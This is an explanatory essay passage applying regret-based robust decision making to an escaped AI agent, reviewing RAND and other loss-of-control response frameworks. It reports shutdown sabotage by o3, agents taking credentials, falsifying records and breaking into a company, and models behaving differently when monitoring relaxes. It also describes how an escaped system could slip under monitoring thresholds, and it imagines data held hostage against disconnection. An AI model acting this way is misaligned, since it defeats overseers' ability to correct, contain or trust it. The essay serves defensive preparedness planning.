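*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Californian water agency applied the method to its 25-year plan. In about 120 of 200 futures, the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate. In these expensive futures, rainfall fell by a tenth or more, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. The plan generally worked unless all three conditions occurred together.

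The analysts chose the 200 futures to cover a range of assumptions and didn't estimate how likely each one was, so the result doesn't mean that the plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing. But the agency now knew what to worry about, and even people who doubted climate change could agree on what would happen to the plan if rainfall dropped.

### A worked example

The company with the copied agent could watch it, isolate the networks it has reached, or shut down every system it might reach. The company considers three possible futures: the agent and any copies stop when their task ends, they spread to gain resources, or the company faces a capable hostile system. The invented costs below are in millions of dollars and include the damage the agents do and the disruption the response causes.

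| Response | Agents stop | Agents spread | Hostile system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 1 | 60 | 100 |
| Isolate affected networks | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Broad shutdown | 50 | 50 | 60 |

Regret is how much worse a response turns out than the best response for the future that occurred. If the agents spread, the loss is 60 from watching and 20 from isolation, so the regret from watching is 40.

| Response | Agents stop | Agents spread | Hostile system | Greatest regret |
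|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Isolate affected networks | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Broad shutdown | 49 | 30 | 0 | 49 |

Isolation has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the robust choice by this measure. It is the best response in only one of the three futures but is never far from the best. A planner who looked only at the worst possible cost would choose the shutdown, because it never costs more than 60. However, the shutdown would cost 50 even if the agents were about to stop by themselves.

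For comparison, suppose the company calculates expected costs and considers only the first two futures. If *p* is the chance that the agents spread, watching costs 1 + 59*p* on average and isolation costs 10 + 10*p*. Isolation is cheaper once *p* passes 9/49, or about 18 per cent. The experts who said 1 and 10 per cent would watch, and the one who said 50 per cent would isolate.

Planners can compare the regret of each response, meaning how much worse it would do than the better option. If the expert who said 1 per cent is right, the average loss from isolating is 8.5 higher than from watching. If the expert who said 50 per cent is right, the average loss from watching is 15.5 higher than from isolating. A company that can't tell which expert to trust therefore risks less by isolating.

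The company can also work out which probabilities would make each response the cheapest on average. With all three futures included, watching is cheapest if the combined chance of the two bad futures is below about 18 per cent. Isolation is cheapest if that combined chance is above about 23 per cent, unless the chance of the hostile system alone is at least 75 per cent. Two officials who put the combined chance at 30 and 70 per cent can therefore still agree to isolate.

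But the robust choice depends on the costs. Suppose one of the networks also carries a hospital's records, so isolating it costs 45 even if the agents stop. The greatest regret from isolation then rises to 44, and watching becomes the robust choice.

Leaving out a possible future can have the same effect. Dropping any one of the three would not change the original answer, but adding a fourth might. Suppose the agent has stolen customer files and arranged for them to be published if it loses its connection. Watching while the company looks for the files costs 30, isolation costs 90 and a shutdown costs 110. The greatest regret across the four futures is now 40 for watching, 60 for isolation and 80 for the shutdown, so the company should watch.

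Lempert and colleagues describe a real example. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions, including that one, and found that renewal would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation. The two agencies had overlooked that politicians tend to help people after a disaster. A response team could just as easily model the agent in great detail and forget that the hosting company might refuse to cooperate.

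### Plans that change course

Planners often make a response more robust by letting it change. An adaptive plan sets out what to do first, which observations (known as signposts) would prompt a change, and what that change would be.

The water agency could keep the first steps of its plan, check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if the gap passed a set limit. That alone reduced the number of expensive futures from about 120 to about 30. The agency also chose to expand its recycling and its storage of water from wet years, which brought the number down to 25. RAND produced these figures for its own method by counting failures in a model. The revised plan succeeds in more of the imagined futures, but this is weaker evidence than a record of real droughts.

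To find signposts, planners can ask which assumptions would make the plan fail if they were wrong. RAND developed this approach to help the American army revise its plans after the Cold War. For example, isolating the copied agent works only if the company has found every network the agent has reached. The company should therefore watch for signs of the same model running elsewhere, and decide now what it will do if it sees them.

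How often a company checks its traffic also matters. The agent would need about 22 hours to send a one-terabyte model over the connection described earlier, so a company that checked once a day could miss the whole transfer.

Adding signposts doesn't always make a response more robust. The table below compares isolation with two adaptive plans, again with invented costs. It assumes that a hostile system knows what the company is looking for.

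| Plan | Agents stop | Agents spread | Hostile system | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch, then isolate if a new copy appears | 2 | 28 | 95 | 35 |
| Isolate, then reconnect after a quiet week | 6 | 20 | 85 | 25 |
| Isolate and stay isolated | 10 | 20 | 70 | 10 |

Watching for new copies works well against agents that spread openly, but a hostile system would avoid making a copy the company could see, and it could stay quiet for a week to get the networks reconnected. The water agency didn't have this problem, because rainfall doesn't depend on what anyone is measuring. Compared with staying isolated, reconnecting saves 4 if the agents were harmless and loses 15 if the system was hostile, so on average it is worth doing only if the harmless future is more than 3.75 times as likely as the hostile one.

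### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher divides incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly into accidental and adversarial ones, and recommends a different kind of response to each. Accidental cases, such as runaway interactions among automated systems, call for circuit-breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange during a crash.

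Against an adversarial system, responders escalate in steps, and more severe steps need authorisation from more senior officials. Responders keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher also sorts both kinds of incident into three classes by how much disruption the incident would justify in response.

| Class | Disruption justified | Accidental case | Adversarial case |
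|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators | Cutting networks, denying computing power |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across countries | Shutting down power and production |

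An adversarial system's expected next move also depends on how capable it is and how widely it has spread. A capable system that has just escaped still relies on machines that responders can identify, a period Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window. The copied agent may be in this window. If so, every new host would make it harder to contain, which favours isolating it today. Disconnecting one machine would achieve very little against a swarm of weaker agents scattered over consumer devices.

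The July attack is hard to classify. The framework treats unplanned coordination among many agents as accidental, and there is little evidence that OpenAI's agents wanted to escape human control. But new agents began leaving messages again after engineers erased the message board, so a circuit-breaker designed for accidents would have reset too early. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how responders would recognise which kind of incident they face.

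A team could partly avoid the problem by tripping a circuit-breaker at once and treating the system as an adversary until there is evidence otherwise. If the incident was an accident, service stays down longer than necessary, but nobody has to determine in the first hour whether it was one.

The circuit-breaker also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) cites experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In these experiments, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage in later tests, but some models still did it. Gruetzemacher recommends that a compromised circuit-breaker disconnect the system by default.

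The proposed rule for moving up a class is less convincing. Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of containment becomes justified when the damage to society roughly equals the damage the containment would cause. This keeps responses in proportion, but damage already done is a poor guide to how much a response would prevent. Suppose a shutdown would cause 50 units of damage, and society has suffered 10 so far, a total that doubles every day. Officials who follow the rule will wait more than two days, though acting at once might have prevented most of the damage. They need a forecast of how the damage will grow, which the rule doesn't supply.

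Gruetzemacher's case for resilience is stronger. Stocks of food and medicine, along with backup power supplies, would make a shutdown less harmful, so officials would be more willing to order one. Suppose that, in the worked example, preparation reduces the harm from a broad shutdown by 25 in every future. The shutdown's greatest regret falls from 49 to 24, while isolation's rises to 35 because the shutdown is now a much better response to the hostile system. Preparation therefore makes the shutdown the robust choice, even without new information about the AI.

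### Three drastic options

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a much worse situation, in which a rogue system has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe. The RAND paper examines three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and AI tools that fight the rogue system. It sets out the conditions each would need to work.

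The military would create an electromagnetic pulse by exploding nuclear weapons in space, and the pulse would burn out electronics on the ground. A single burst produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 of them. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may have similar protection. The power grid is probably more vulnerable, but people need it too. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

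Using an electromagnetic pulse assumes that the system will depend on unprotected electronics more than people will. If the system has shielded robots or backups, the pulse would mostly disable the equipment of the people fighting it. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

An internet shutdown would work only if the system needs the public internet to copy itself or coordinate. Officials could try to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. But other computers store copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI system might not need names, since it could use the numerical addresses directly.

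Officials could also try to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that traffic follows, but many of those operators are outside the United States. Cutting physical connections would be even harder, because there are more than a thousand exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but would leave slower routes open.

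Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would then have to find and remove it without using the internet themselves.

The AI tools come in two forms. A "hunter/killer" AI would track the rogue system from machine to machine and delete it, while "digital vermin" would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power it needs. A hunter might win because it could use whole data centres while the rogue system had to scavenge for machines. But it might also need so much independence that people lost control of it too. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them after containment, to clear out what remains of the rogue system, because they can't quickly cut off what it needs to keep running.

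Adding a speculative option can distort a regret table. Suppose the company adds a hunter that would lead to a loss of 60 in each of the milder futures, because it breaks into other people's computers, but only 20 against the hostile system. The lowest loss against that system is now 20, so isolation's greatest regret rises from 10 to 50. The shutdown's is still 49 and the hunter's is 59, so the shutdown now ranks ahead of isolation, though the company hasn't changed its estimates for either.

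One remedy is to count the futures in which each response keeps its regret below a tolerable limit, say 15. Isolation does so in two of the three futures, watching and the hunter in one each, and the shutdown in none. Planners could also sensibly leave the hunter out of the table until somebody has built one.

Vermeer finds that none of the options is reliable and concludes that prevention and advance coordination matter more. The paper shows that responders would have few good options of this kind by the time they needed them. It deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, so it doesn't show that responders would be helpless.

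### Deciding when to escalate

Both frameworks depend on someone noticing in time that an incident is getting worse. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response and no agreement on the best warning signs. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

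The report therefore forecasts only that a system left alone may gather resources, and its recommendations rely on little more than that. It recommends that AI developers write down who can escalate an incident and rehearse escalating one, and that governments track large amounts of computing power and consider requiring companies to report incidents. A company would need a clear chain of command whether the copied agent was finishing an errand or preparing an attack. Some players in the exercises run by Smith and colleagues looked for steps like these, which would help no matter who was to blame.

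Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly propose a warning system for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They borrowed the approach from intelligence agencies, which watched for troop movements and missile preparations during the Cold War. The system's seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Warning levels run from zero, when observers have seen none of these, to five.

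| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two signs together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Failed controls and harm on a large scale |

The levels would have been hard to apply in July. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, which points to Level 1. But they also gathered credentials without permission, falsified records and broke into a real company, which looks more like Level 4. Officials could have cited the scale either to play down the attack or to warn about it.

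Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect humans to lose control gradually as AI systems gain influence over social and economic decisions. If that is right, officials should have time to notice a move from one warning level to the next. The researchers acknowledge that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond. If a single capable system escaped and stayed hidden, the warning level might not change.

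The scale also doesn't include a response for each level. To turn it into an adaptive plan, a government would have to attach an action to each one, such as calling in outside investigators at Level 3. Otherwise officials would be arguing about how to respond after the situation had already reached Level 4.

### What the method leaves to judgement

Critics can fairly say that robust decision making moves the guesswork from the probabilities to the list of futures and the loss assigned to each outcome. In the worked example, a planner who preferred watching the agents to isolating them could get that answer by raising the loss from isolation or adding the future with the stolen files. The method doesn't prevent this, but it makes the disputed numbers visible so that other people can challenge them. A planner can also calculate how far a loss would have to move before the answer changed. The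 example sets the loss from isolating harmless agents at 10, and it would have to exceed 41 for watching to become the robust choice. If nobody thinks the loss could be that high, planners don't need to settle whether it is 8 or 15.

Planners who minimise their greatest regret still have to make some judgements about probability. The method gives a one-in-a-million future the same influence as a likely one, so they have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and leaving one out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

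A response that guards against every future may also be too expensive to use repeatedly. Suppose a company deals with 100 escaped agents, of which 95 would have stopped on their own and five would have spread. Isolating all of them costs 1,050, while watching them costs 395. When incidents are frequent and small, a company can learn how often each outcome occurs and minimise its expected cost. Robustness is worth paying for when an event is rare and the company might not survive a mistake, but the company still needs a forecast to decide which kind of incident has just begun.

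Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster, whatever course advanced AI takes, and keeping its options open. This aim is robust, but a government can't afford to prepare fully for everything. It will probably get the most from measures that help in several futures, such as backup power, which would also be useful after a storm.

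The most serious objection is that an AI system that knows the signposts can avoid triggering them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe further Palisade experiments in which models changed course when they inferred that an action would bring intervention. Some behaved well during explicit evaluation but switched strategies once monitoring seemed to relax. An escaped system could similarly adjust its behavior to avoid crossing any threshold it had read about.

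Planners can choose signposts that the system can't avoid without giving something up. Suppose an alarm sounds when more than one gigabyte a day leaves a network. A system that stayed below the limit would need almost three years to send out a one-terabyte model, so the alarm would delay it even without sounding. With access to 100 such networks, the system would need only about ten days, so the company would also have to compare traffic across networks. The company could also keep the exact limits secret and vary its checks, since being unpredictable helps defenders as well as attackers.

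Signposts for relaxing a response need even more care, because a system can meet many of them by doing nothing. The dormant copies that Gruetzemacher worries about could stay inactive for a month while a small program checked the news for reports that governments were lifting emergency measures. Responders would do better to reconnect a network after they had wiped or replaced its machines and changed every password, whether or not anything had happened since. Replacing everything would give nearly complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would pay for it unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

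Secrecy also has a drawback, because a plan can't deter a system that doesn't know about it. Gruetzemacher hopes that credible containment plans would deter a system from trying to take control. Governments could announce that they will respond but keep the triggers secret. Even then, deterrence would work only on a system that expects to do better by waiting, and one that expects its developers to replace it soon may take the risk anyway.
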